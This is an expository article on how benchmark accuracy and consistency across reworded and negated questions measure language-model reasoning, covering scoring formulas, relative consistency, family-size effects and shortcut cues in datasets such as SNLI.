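# Accuracy without consistency: shortcuts, negation and the limits of benchmark gains in language-model reasoning

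## What a reasoning benchmark measures and what it leaves out

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, on 350 logic questions and on four reworded versions of each that tested the same logic. The model answered 98.9% of the 350 questions correctly, but it got a question and all four of its reworded versions right only 60.3% of the time. The second figure is lower because it counts a success only when all five related answers are right.

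A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives, and it answers a question by writing a continuation. To judge how well such programs reason, researchers mostly count their correct answers on a benchmark.

### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the answer key.

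Accuracy is the share of single questions that the model answers correctly, so 346 right answers out of 350 make 98.9%. Marking is usually automatic. Gu and Chen told their models to finish with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a script compared that answer with the key. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching of this kind at least in part, and 40.7% use no other metric. The score doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a proof, and random guessing would score about 50% on a yes/no test with balanced answers.

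A benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if its score is good evidence about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. Many benchmarks borrow their questions from human examinations or older datasets, and examiners rarely set the same question in several phrasings. This is a weakness because language models are known to be sensitive to small changes of phrasing, so Bean and colleagues recommend adding such variations.

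### Prompts, examples and training

An accuracy figure applies to a model under particular test conditions, which differ in how much help the model gets. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains the task but no solved examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples before the question. This usage goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the original illustration, which consists of an instruction to translate English into French, a few pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and then "cheese" for the model to translate.

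Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without changing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text. GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights, through further training on examples of the task that makes the right answers more probable. It also typically uses far more examples. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, fine-tuned a range of older models on English tasks with training sets of about 2,500 to 393,000 examples. A fine-tuned model has therefore usually been trained on a lot of text from the same source as the test questions, including any quirks of that source.

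A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives two ways to elicit one: solved examples that include their intermediate steps, or the sentence "Let's think step by step". Many recent models write such steps unasked, and some have a setting for how many. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) built an ordering task. On the original versions of that task, GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question at its low setting and about 2,050 at its high setting.

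### One question in five forms

Two statements are logically equivalent when no possible situation makes one true and the other false. Anyone who reasons correctly must give equivalent questions the same answer. A question family is a base question together with its reworded, equivalent or negated versions; some papers call this a contrast set or bundle. The family below follows the pattern of Gu and Chen's example but uses a window instead of wet ground.

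| Form | Facts and question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, Anna closes the window. It is raining. Does Anna close the window? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If Anna does not close the window, it is not raining. It is raining. Does Anna close the window? | Yes |
| Double negation | Facts as in the base. Is it not the case that Anna does not close the window? | Yes |
| Passive voice | Facts as in the base. Is the window closed by Anna? | Yes |
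| Negation | Facts as in the base. Is it the case that Anna does not close the window? | No |

The contrapositive of an "if" statement swaps its two halves and negates both. For example, "If it is raining, Anna closes the window" becomes "If Anna leaves the window open, it is not raining." The two are equivalent because each is false only when it is raining and Anna leaves the window open. The contrapositive takes an extra step to use, however. To work out from it what Anna does when it is raining, the reader has to suppose that she leaves the window open, conclude that it is not raining, notice the contradiction, and drop the supposition. Swapping the halves without negating them gives a different claim. "If Anna closes the window, it is raining" is false on a dry day when she closes it to shut out noise.

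Negations cancel in pairs, so only an odd number of them flips the answer. Gu and Chen use up to three, in a question about whether cats are mammals, where the right answer is "No". The exception is "Cannot be determined", which stays the same under any number of negations, because facts that leave open whether Anna closes the window also leave open whether she does not. As a control, Gu and Chen use the passive voice, which rearranges the words without changing any logical operator. If a model handled the passive well but the contrapositive badly, its trouble would be with the logic rather than with rewording in general.

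The negated question is deliberately stiff. Gu and Chen's own version is shorter ("Is the ground not wet?"), but English speakers often hear a question like that as a request to confirm that the ground *is* wet, so "Yes" can be a sensible reply. Gu and Chen audited the wording and labels by hand but did not measure agreement among annotators. Some errors on such items may come from the ambiguous English wording.

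Consistency is the share of question families in which the model answers every version correctly, so one wrong answer means the family doesn't count. Coherence is weaker. It requires only that the answers within a family fit together logically, whether or not they are correct. A model that answered "No" to the first four questions in the table and "Yes" to the last would be coherent but wrong on all five. Many papers use "consistency" to mean agreement between answers, which is closer to coherence. The two need separate names because a model can gain one without the other.

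The position of a negation can also change a sentence's meaning. "Anna did not promise to close the window" and "Anna promised not to close the window" use nearly the same words, but only the second commits her to leaving it open. The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is called the negation's scope, which includes the promise in the first sentence but only the closing in the second.

A reader who only notices the word "not" will treat two sentences alike even when the scope of the negation differs. The reading-comprehension dataset from *CONDAQA* (2022) tests for this by including three edited versions of each passage. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) lists them: one paraphrases the negation, one changes its scope, and one removes it. The best model of the time reached 73.26% accuracy and 42.18% consistency, while people reached an estimated 91.94% and 81.58%.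 Consistency is the harder test, so even careful human readers can be expected to score lower on it, but the model's drop was about three times as large as theirs.

### Why one score cannot separate inference from a cue

Suppose a model ignores the weather and answers "No" if the question itself contains the word "not" and "Yes" otherwise. On the window family, it gets the base question, the contrapositive, the passive and the negation right and misses only the double negation. It would score 80% on a benchmark made of such families without doing any inference. If the benchmark left out double negations, as one with simple questions easily might, the model would score 100%.

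The word "not" is here a superficial correlation, or cue, which is a feature of the text that predicts the right answer in a dataset but has no bearing on the inference. A shortcut is a rule learned from cues that gives right answers on the benchmark and fails where the cues are absent or reversed. Measuring consistency exposes this particular shortcut because the rule fails one version in every family and so scores zero on consistency.

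Real models show some signs of this too. A baseline in *CONDAQA* that was given the questions without the passages still scored 52.32% accuracy, with 11.80% consistency. Jiang and Zhai cite a 2025 result from Chung and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored higher on two logical-reasoning benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. These results show that a model can get a respectable score without the inference that the benchmark is supposed to measure, which makes the score ambiguous. They don't show that current models rely on cues for most of their right answers.

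Measuring accuracy separately on reworded questions does not remove the ambiguity. Jiang and Zhai's ordering task describes a line of people through comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks about the two people at the ends. A matched version reverses some of the comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the matched ones, but on 32.9% of the pairs it got exactly one of the two right. Its average accuracy barely changed because it lost and gained nearly equal numbers of correct answers.

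Consistency is better evidence of reasoning than accuracy is, but it is not proof. In Jiang and Zhai's task, the person at the front of the line is never behind anyone, so a single comparison that mentions that person settles the answer, however long the line is. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut, which means a model could pass every version of the task without ever combining the comparisons.

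### Where related questions arise

The ambiguity matters little when someone asks one question and can check the reply, but it matters more when the questions are connected. A lawyer may ask whether a contract allows termination without notice and later whether it requires notice; a doctor may ask whether a drug is safe in kidney disease and then whether it is unsafe. Gu and Chen name legal reasoning and medical diagnosis as fields where a model that contradicts itself across equivalent questions should not be trusted, even if it does well on single ones. They argue this but did not measure it, as their questions come from templates and none concerns a real case.

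Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, argue that how consistent a model needs to be depends on what happens to its wrong answers. If a person or a program can catch an error and try again, the model only has to answer correctly for one of several wordings of a question. It has to answer correctly for every wording if errors may pass unnoticed or the output feeds straight into another system. About half of the model pairs they compared at nearly equal average performance swapped rank depending on which requirement applied.

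The same problem is more acute in safety testing, because a tester has to choose some wording to find out what a model would approve of. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) audited ethical judgements by presenting models with actions in positive and negated sentences. Open-source models endorsed the action 29% of the time when the sentence said someone *should* do it. When the sentence said they should *not*, the implied endorsement was 80%, because disagreeing with "They should NOT rob the store" logically counts as approving of the robbery. The models may not approve of any of the actions and may be answering as if the "not" were absent, which is the paper's preferred explanation. A tester who used only one of the two wordings could still badly misjudge what the models approve of.

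### Three patterns of change

When a new prompt, more training or longer reasoning alters a model's results, accuracy and consistency need not move together. Three patterns recur in the literature:

- Both measures rise, but consistency lags behind accuracy.
- Accuracy rises and consistency falls.
- Consistency rises and correctness does not.

Jiang and Zhai found that training improved accuracy more than consistency. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using rewards for right answers and a bonus for agreement between the two versions of a question. On a pair of relation words kept out of training, accuracy on the original questions rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, while agreement between versions, whether right or wrong, rose from 57.3% to 73.3%. These results imply that the model got both versions right on about 65% of question pairs, up from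 33%. This is a large gain, but many of the model's right answers still depended on the wording.

Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its built-in reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered consistency, the share of questions the model got right under every wording, by 4.4 points. The wordings were all paraphrases, so the result doesn't directly show how reasoning affects the handling of negation. On GSM8K, turning reasoning on improved consistency by more than accuracy in all six sizes of the model, so the MMLU pattern doesn't hold for longer reasoning in general.

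A model can easily be consistent without being correct if consistency only means that its answers agree. Jang and colleagues trained one small model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it reached 100% agreement by labelling every pair "equivalent". In a less obvious case, Jiang and Zhai disabled selected attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, in Qwen3-8B. Agreement between answers to different versions of a question rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy on the original questions fell from 64.5% to 59.0%. Calculated from the published figures, the share of pairs with both answers right stayed near 52% and the share with both wrong grew from roughly 29% to 41%, so nearly all of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

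Some people use agreement as a stand-in for truth when no answer key exists, and there is some support for doing so. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found across six benchmarks that answers that stay the same when irrelevant context is added are more likely to be correct. But they also found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered consistently but wrongly, and *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that no signal based on agreement can detect such errors.

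## How consistency is scored and how it can fall while accuracy rises

Testers can score consistency by grouping paraphrases of the same question into families and counting either the families in which every answer is correct or those in which all the answers match. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase in each family scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Even the first, stricter measure changes with accuracy, so a rise or fall in it means little unless we know how much accuracy alone would have changed it.

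### Scores with and without an answer key

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, defined the strict score for families that they built by hand, with small edits that usually change the right answer:

consistency = families with every version right ÷ all families

They also point out that failing a family shows the model's rule is wrong somewhere near that question, but passing one doesn't confirm that the rule is right, because nobody can write out every possible variant.

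Coherence needs no answer key. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, asked models whether sentences such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds" were true. They counted a model as coherent if it gave the two sentences opposite labels, whichever way round:

coherence = families whose answers fit together ÷ all families

The aim was to test how a model handles negation separately from its factual knowledge. A model can detect that the two sentences can't both be true even if it has no information about birds.

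Paraphrases should all get the same answer, so for them coherence means agreement. A model that always answers "Yes" has perfect agreement on any set of paraphrases, but its answers become incoherent once the set includes a negated question. In tests by Jang and colleagues, a small model labelled every sentence pair "equivalent". This gave it 100% agreement and 68.4% accuracy, because 68.4% of the pairs were equivalent. People who took the same test matched the answer key on only 59.3% of pairs, but gave the same judgement on 91.9% when the two sentences were swapped. They may have used a different standard for "same meaning" than the answer key. An agreement score can't show whether answers come from applying a consistent standard or from giving every pair the same label.

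Agreement scores also need a correction for luck, since two random yes/no answers match half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that meets a condition and then, in a separate prompt, to judge whether it does. In one test the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right option, and then answers the rewritten question. They adjusted each rate for chance:

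adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes/no test, 75% raw agreement therefore becomes 50%. The ten models averaged 40% on the "None of the above" test.

Researchers dispute whether agreement is a good sign. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their scores with a set of physician-validated clinical mistakes and found that more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This is a correlation across only ten models. Wu and colleagues compared single answers instead of whole models and found the opposite tendency, though its strength depended heavily on the subject. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stability score about 92% of the time on arithmetic word problems and about 60% of the time on high-school statistics (chance is 50% for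 both). Both results can hold, because a model's steadier answers can be its better ones even if steadier models are not better overall.

### Scoring a variant only if the original was right

Simple counts of changed answers can also be unfair to a model. *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives an example from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing. In one sentence, a man asks for six pepperoni pizzas and two six-packs of soft drinks, which officers delivered. In the other, he asks for six pizzas and soda, which police delivered. The answer key labels the pair equivalent. In the negated version, the police did *not* deliver them, so the correct answer becomes "not equivalent".

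Now suppose a model thinks the pepperoni matters and answers "not equivalent" to the original pair. It should answer "not equivalent" to the negated pair too, and that answer is correct, but a score that expects the answer to change marks it as a contradiction. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore added a score that looks only at items where the model got the original right. Stated as a success rate, it is:

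conditional score = families with original and variant right ÷ families with original right

Much of ChatGPT's apparent trouble with negation on MRPC came from misjudging the original pairs. It failed to change its answer on 26.0% of the negated pairs, but on only 7.0% of those whose original it had judged correctly. Together, these figures imply that it misjudged at least a fifth of the originals.

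Conditioning on correct answers can also make a model look worse. In another task, ChatGPT decided whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, whose order should not matter. Swapping the sentences changed its answer on 20.0% of all items and on 25.8% of the items it had initially answered correctly, so it changed right answers more often than wrong ones.

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) had already made a similar distinction, between a global and a conditional rate of rule violations. One of its rules is that if a first sentence contradicts a second, the second contradicts the first. Pairs without any contradiction can't break this rule, so including them, as the global rate does, makes the violation rate look smaller.

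The weakness of a conditional score is that its denominator depends on which originals the model gets right. Two models with different accuracy are therefore scored on different sets of variants, and the weaker model's set may contain only easy ones. A model that gets only one of 100 originals right, and then gets that original's variant right, scores 100%. Multiplying the conditional score by accuracy on the originals gives plain consistency for pairs, so readers can calculate it when a paper reports both numbers.

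### How accuracy limits consistency

Suppose a model takes a test with n pairs of questions, each with an original and one variant. Let a be the number of right answers out of 2n, c the number of consistent pairs, with both answers right, and h the number of pairs with exactly one right. Each consistent pair adds two right answers and each of the h pairs adds one, so a = 2c + h.

Two limits follow. The number of half-right pairs, h = a − 2c, can't be negative, so c is at most half of a. The number of pairs with no right answer is n − c − h, which works out as n − a + c. That can't be negative either, so c is at least a − n. Together:

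max(0, a − n) ≤ c ≤ ⌊a/2⌋

The brackets on the right mean rounding down. In percentages, the consistency of a set of pairs is at most the accuracy and at least twice the accuracy minus 100. At 75% accuracy, consistency is between 50% and 75%, and at 95% accuracy, it is between 90% and 95%.

Between these limits, the two measures can move in opposite directions. The table gives an example with five pairs, where each number is the count of right answers in a pair.

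| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| After | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The model has gained one right answer in each of the last two pairs and lost one in the third. Accuracy rises by one answer. Consistency falls because the third pair is no longer fully right and the last two, now half right, earn no credit. A new shortcut could produce this change. If each pair is a yes/no question and its negation, a model that starts answering "Yes" to everything in the last three pairs gets one answer right in each, whatever it answered before.

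Because h = a − 2c, the gap between accuracy and consistency is always half the share of half-right pairs. In the table, that share grows from zero to 60%, so the gap grows from zero to 30 points. The lower limit on consistency also restricts how far it can fall while accuracy rises. At 80% accuracy, at least 60% of the pairs must be fully right, so a model that starts with 60% consistency can drop below that level only while its accuracy is under 80%.

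These limits hold only if accuracy is measured on all versions of the questions. Gu and Chen report 98.9% accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini on the original questions alone, which is why its consistency could be as low as 60.3%.

### Relative consistency

A model with 7 right answers out of 10 must have at least two consistent pairs and at most three. Whether two is a poor result depends on how likely it is. Jacob Johnson and Ana Marasović work this out in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* by counting all the ways the same number of right answers could be distributed across the pairs.

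Six right answers can be distributed across five pairs in 210 ways, of which 80 give one consistent pair, 120 give two and 10 give three. The model in the first row of the table has three consistent pairs. All 210 arrangements have three or fewer, so its relative consistency is 100%. Seven right answers can be distributed in 120 ways, of which 80 give two consistent pairs and 40 give three. The model in the second row has two, and 80 of the 120 arrangements have no more than two, so its relative consistency is 66.7%.

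The general formula uses C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things out of x:

M(a) = C(2n, a)

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

relative consistency = [m(c_min, a) + … + m(c, a)] ÷ M(a)

M(a) is the number of all arrangements with a right answers, and m(c, a) is the number of those with exactly c consistent pairs. We get m(c, a) by multiplying the number of ways to choose which c pairs are fully right, the number of ways to choose which of the remaining pairs hold the a − 2c leftover right answers, one each, and the number of ways to choose whether the original or the variant is right in each of those pairs. For seven right answers and two consistent pairs, this gives 10 × 1 × 8 = 80. The sum runs from the lowest possible number of consistent pairs, c_min, up to the model's own. The paper's abstract describes the measure the other way round, as the chance that an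 equally accurate model would be *more* consistent, but the formula and the published results follow the definition given here, in which a higher score is better.

In the toy example, two consistent pairs is the worst possible result with seven right answers, yet it still scores 66.7% because the sum includes arrangements that tie with the model's result. Ties matter much less on a test of a hundred pairs.

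Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure on a simulated test of that size. The first model gets 130 answers and 45 pairs right, and the second gets 150 answers and 55 pairs right. If the right answers were spread at random, 130 of them would complete about 42 pairs and 150 would complete about 56. The first model therefore gets more pairs right than expected by chance and the second slightly fewer, although the second scores higher on both ordinary measures. The last two rows of the table show the results of simpler measures that Johnson and Marasović consider as alternatives.

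| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Consistency | 45% | 55% |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |
| Position between the lowest and highest possible consistency | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Consistent pairs among pairs with at least one right answer | 52.9% | 57.9% |

Johnson and Marasović would still choose the second model for practical use. They recommend relative consistency for comparing training methods, to see which one makes right answers come in pairs. They prefer it to the simpler measures because it has a probabilistic interpretation. But the measure in the last row ranks the two models in the opposite order, so whether the first is "more consistent for its accuracy" depends on the measure.

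Three artificial models show that each score can be gamed. Their test has 100 pairs, each made of a yes/no question and its negation.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Consistency | Coherence | Conditional score | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | almost 0% |
| Gets every answer wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% | undefined | 100% |
| Gets one pair right and all else wrong | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

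A model that gets everything wrong has a relative consistency of 100%, because there is only one way to get everything wrong. Johnson and Marasović propose relative consistency as a supplement to plain consistency, and the last two rows show why it can't replace that measure.

### Earlier results in a new light

Johnson and Marasović applied their measure to four of the ten tests published by Gardner and colleagues. The parsing test covers the grammatical structure of sentences. PERSPECTRUM tests whether a model can tell if a statement supports or opposes a claim, ROPES covers causes and effects in a passage, and MC-TACO covers times and durations. The column for random scatter was calculated from the published accuracy figures.

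| Test | Pairs | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency under random scatter | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.5% | near 0% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 95.2% |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency but score at opposite ends of the new measure. Gardner and colleagues had already explained the parser's result. In their test sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders", "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser, which had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, almost never changed its choice when the end of the sentence changed. Like the always-"Yes" model, it therefore tended to get exactly one sentence of each pair right.

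High values of relative consistency need more caution. The MC-TACO model's consistency is 8.0%, only 1.3 percentage points above the 6.7% expected if its correct answers were scattered at random. Its relative consistency is still 95.2%, because the test has 646 pairs and random arrangements rarely produce even a small excess on a test that large. Johnson and Marasović conclude that the model, despite its low consistency, has generalised well within the few cases it gets right. But relative consistency indicates how unlikely an excess is under random scatter, and it may be close to 100% when the excess is tiny.

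Ordinary training treats each question separately, even when two questions are closely related, such as one asking which of two plant genera has more species and another asking which has fewer. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (2021) explains that such questions usually appear far apart during training, so a model gets only a weak, indirect signal about how they are related. Dua and colleagues propose contrastive estimation, which compares related questions and answers side by side. The model has to score each question higher with its own answer than with the answer to the other question.

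On 844 pairs from ROPES, adding contrastive estimation to ordinary training raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and consistency from 52.1% to 64.7%. Adding unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of wrong answers, gave 68.3% accuracy and 55.6% consistency. Relative consistency was 100.0% in all three cases, and Johnson and Marasović present this as how consistency should improve.

However, a measure that starts at its ceiling can't show an improvement, and with this many pairs only a large deterioration would lower it. A comparison with random scatter is more informative. If correct answers had been scattered at random, consistency would have been 43.2% at the old accuracy and 58.7% at the new one, a rise of 15.5 points. Actual consistency rose by 12.6 points. Contrastive estimation did make the model answer more complete pairs correctly, which is useful in itself, but the published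 figures don't show that it made correct answers come in pairs more often than higher accuracy alone would have.

Johnson and Marasović also trained UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, on *CONDAQA*, the dataset of passages with edited negations. Here the two ordinary measures do move apart. On pairs of an original passage and a version without the negation, the smaller of their two models had these results:

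| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive estimation only | 66.84% | 43.37% | 26.64% |
| Ordinary training only | 67.09% | 42.35% | 10.06% |
| Both, with equal weight | 68.11% | 44.39% | 19.37% |

Ordinary training gave higher accuracy and lower consistency than contrastive estimation, but the difference was very small. The percentages fit a test of 196 pairs, which would mean that ordinary training produced one more right answer and two fewer consistent pairs. This follows the pattern in the five-pair example, but it could easily be chance. Combining the two methods raised both ordinary measures above those for contrastive estimation alone, but relative consistency fell from 26.64% to 19.37%. Johnson and Marasović call this a suboptimal way of improving consistency.

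Relative consistency can change sharply on a test of this size. On pairs in which the edit changed the scope of the negation, the combined method got the same number of consistent pairs as ordinary training but answered two fewer individual questions correctly. Because it got fewer questions right, its relative consistency rose from 17.10% to 30.43%. Johnson and Marasović suggest that the model may have unlearned a few isolated answers without losing any complete pair.

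The contrast between kinds of edit is more informative. With ordinary training, the same model reached 66.33% accuracy and 58.16% consistency on pairs of an original and a paraphrase. If its right answers had been scattered at random, consistency would have been about 44%. When the edit removed the negation, accuracy was nearly the same but consistency was 42.35%, slightly below the 45% expected from random scatter. So the model got both answers in a pair right more often than chance when the meaning stayed the same, and slightly less often than chance when the negation was removed. One would expect this from a model that often repeats its answer regardless of the edit. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, did better on the pairs without negation, with 76.79% accuracy, 60.71% consistency and a relative consistency of 88.68%.

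### The assumption of equal difficulty

Johnson and Marasović treat every arrangement as equally likely in their count, which makes sense only if all questions are equally difficult. They acknowledge that in practice questions differ in difficulty, and that the count also ignores any built-in tendencies of the model. The result can therefore be too high or too low.

Suppose that a model always gets both versions right in half of 100 pairs, because they are easy, and guesses each answer in the other half with a 50% chance of being right. Its accuracy would be about 75% and its consistency about 62%, compared with 56% under random scatter. Its relative consistency would exceed 99% because the easy pairs are easy in both versions, even though the model answers each version independently.

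Suppose instead that the variants are harder than the originals, and that the model gets 95% of the originals and 55% of the variants right, with independent errors. Accuracy is again 75%, but consistency is about 52%, and relative consistency drops below 5%. The model looks unusually inconsistent only because one kind of question is harder.

MC-TACO comes close to this second case. Gardner and colleagues reported a score of 38.0% on the original questions and 14.0% on the edited ones, and Johnson and Marasović used the average, 26.0%. At that average, up to 26% of the pairs could be consistent. But the model got only 14.0% of the edited questions right, so at most 14% of the pairs could be consistent, and its 8.0% is more than half of that maximum. Readers can make this correction when a paper reports accuracy separately for each version.

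### The effect of family size

Consistency is harder to achieve on larger families, even for the same model. If a model gets each version right with probability p, and its errors on different versions are independent, it gets all k versions right with probability p^k. The table gives the consistency of a model with 90% accuracy, along with the lowest and highest values possible at that accuracy.

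| Versions per family | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |

By the same reasoning as for pairs, the number of consistent families among n families of k versions each lies between max(0, a − n(k − 1)) and ⌊a/k⌋.

If a model answers 90.4% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all five versions of a question right about 60% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini nearly matches this in Gu and Chen's test. Their results for each kind of rewording imply that it answered at least 90.5% of all 1,750 questions correctly. The fifth power of that is 60.6%, almost exactly the reported consistency of 60.3%. About eight points of the gap between 98.9% accuracy on the original questions and 60.3% consistency arise because the reworded versions are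 harder for the model, which is evidence of trouble with logical form. The other thirty points are what one would expect from requiring five right answers from a model with independent errors, and would appear on any test that groups questions in fives, with or without negation.

Errors are often far from independent. The best early model on *CONDAQA* had 73.26% accuracy, which would give about 29% consistency over four versions if errors were independent, but it reached 42.18%. The effect may be stronger in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions for which Gardner and colleagues wrote almost five edited versions per original. The model they tested answered 86.1% of the originals and 71.1% of the edited questions correctly. If all families were the same size and errors were independent, it would have been consistent on about 17% of them. It was consistent on 59.0%, probably because its errors were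 concentrated in certain families. A model may therefore show a wide gap between accuracy and consistency even though it tends to answer related questions correctly together. The parser's errors, by contrast, were distributed across pairs in close to the way that would minimize consistency.

Relative consistency can also be misleading for large families. The smaller UnifiedQA model with ordinary training had a relative consistency of 99.92% on full *CONDAQA* families of four, but 17.10% on pairs in which one version changed the scope of the negation and 10.06% on pairs in which one version removed it. The model handled paraphrases well, and these raised the value for the whole family. Johnson and Marasović warn of this and recommend pairs in which only one version has the feature under study.

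Coherence also falls as the number of sentences about a fact grows. A model that guesses labels at random will give a sentence and its negation opposite labels half the time. With k sentences about the same fact, only two of the 2^k possible sets of labels are coherent. García-Ferrero and colleagues used between 2 and 27 sentence templates for each fact, and random answers were coherent less than 1% of the time. On sentences about true facts, the best model they tested without fine-tuning labelled 86.1% of the affirmative sentences and 96.1% of the negative ones correctly, but it was coherent on 46.4% of the facts.

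## How superficial correlations yield right answers

A low consistency score shows that some of a model's right answers depend on the wording of the question, but not which feature of the wording matters. Often that feature is a cue, meaning a superficial feature that correlates with the right answer. A cue can raise a benchmark score only if it is in the training data, the model learns it, and the test questions also contain it.

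### How a cue gets into a dataset

In natural-language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). SNLI, a widely used dataset, has about 550,000 such pairs for training. Its premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. A worker who needs a false statement about a boy in a large pool can save effort by writing "Nobody is in a pool".

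Many of them did much the same. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 training hypotheses with the phrase "nobody is", and every one of them was a contradiction. Other phrases also gave the label away:

| Phrase in the hypothesis | Label | Share of cases with that label | Likely habit behind it |
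|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | Contradiction | 100% | Denying what the caption describes |
| "is sleeping" | Contradiction | 86% | Replacing the activity in the caption |
| "an animal" | Entailment | 83% | Replacing "dog" with something more general |
| "tall human" | Neutral | 100% | Adding a detail that the caption leaves out |

The meaning of these phrases does not determine the label. "Nobody is in the pool" would be true given a caption about an empty pool, but the training data has no such pair.

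To find phrases like these automatically, Román Jaimes scores each one by how common it is with a label and how much it raises the probability of that label:

score = log(number of cases with the phrase and the label) × log(P(label given the phrase) ÷ P(label))

"Nobody is" scores 8.26 for contradiction. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of the hypotheses that contain it are contradictions, compared with 33% of all hypotheses, so its score is about 2.4. An older version of the measure, which uses the plain count instead of its logarithm, ranks "in the" first.

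### How training picks it up and testing rewards it

Training corrects the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong labels. If the right label is "contradiction" and the model assigns it a probability of 33%, the correction is proportional to 67%. Once the model assigns it 98%, the correction is proportional to only 2%.

The training error depends on which label the model favours, not why. The model can reduce the error on all 1,784 pairs by linking "nobody is" to contradiction, without using the premise. Comparing the two sentences would also reduce the error, but is more complicated to learn. Once the model has learned the simpler rule, these pairs contribute almost nothing towards learning to compare the sentences.

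*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in large language models, where shortcuts reduce training error but hinder reasoning that generalizes. It also reports a way to identify the training examples that teach shortcuts. The weight changes these examples produce agree poorly with those that a separate set of validation examples would produce, and they depend mostly on the words of the final answer.

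Large models also learn correlations during pretraining on general text. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) warns that if two names often occur together in that text, a model may seem to have combined two facts when it has only associated the names. Fine-tuning can add more correlations. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025), new knowledge generally comes with strong spurious correlations if the fine-tuning examples cover only a narrow domain. Even a few solved examples in a prompt can contain a superficial cue.

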